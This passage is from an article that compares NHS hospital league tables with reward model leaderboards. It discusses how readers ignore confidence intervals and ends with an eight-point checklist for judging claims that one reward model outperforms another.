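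Most published criticism of the tables is about what they measure more than their sampling error. The Nuffield Trust, another health think tank, warned in *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) that trusts might concentrate on whatever raises their rank fastest. NHS Providers, in *Basic rankings can't give patients the full picture* (2025), added that even a small data error could change a trust's place a lot. The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) found flaws in the tables' design after a year of use. According to a summary by the TRFT Library and Knowledge Service (2026), the analysis identifies five problems and concludes that the tables should be built more simply and consistently. Similar criticisms apply to reward model benchmarks, where developers tune to the test, labels can be wrong and the choice of domains is open to dispute.

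### Whether readers use the intervals

There is little evidence on how readers use rankings, and most of it is discouraging. English newspapers omitted the confidence intervals when they printed school results. Many patients don't use rankings. NHS Providers cites research in which patients who had a choice of hospital usually relied on their family doctor's advice or their own past experience. Making more patients aware of the choice did little to improve hospitals, because so few exercised it.

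These findings may not carry over to developers choosing reward models, who are more numerate than the average patient and have more reason to read a table closely. But the findings do suggest that an interval in a separate tab or an appendix will have little effect. A leaderboard operator can make the uncertainty hard to miss by printing "1–2" instead of "1" in the rank column and by alphabetizing models that the data can't separate. Some readers will still sort by score and quote the top result, but the leaderboard won't show that order by default.

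### A checklist for a claim that one reward model beats another

1. **How big is the lead compared with its own error?** Look for a paired standard error. Without one, a lead on RewardBench 2 between two models named in advance should be about 3.0 points if errors are unrelated, or 2.2 at a correlation of 0.5.
2. **Who picked the pair, and when?** If someone chose the two models after seeing all 21 scores, those thresholds rise to about 5.5 and 3.9 points (own calculation, from Tukey's test).
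3. **How many versions did the developer try?** A narrow lead may not survive even two or three.
4. **Does one domain supply the lead?** Remove each domain in turn. Without Precise IF, the RewardBench 2 leader has almost no lead.
5. **Could the model have learned the benchmark's mistakes?** Ask what it was trained on, and whether anyone has rechecked the labels.
6. **Is the claim about a checkpoint or a recipe?** A claim about a recipe needs several training runs.
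7. **Has anyone tried the model in the intended use?** Evidence from best-of-N selection says little about reinforcement learning, especially with a policy from another model family.
8. **Would the difference matter if it were real?** If a cheaper model is within the gap that the developer can tolerate, the order of the two is not worth settling.
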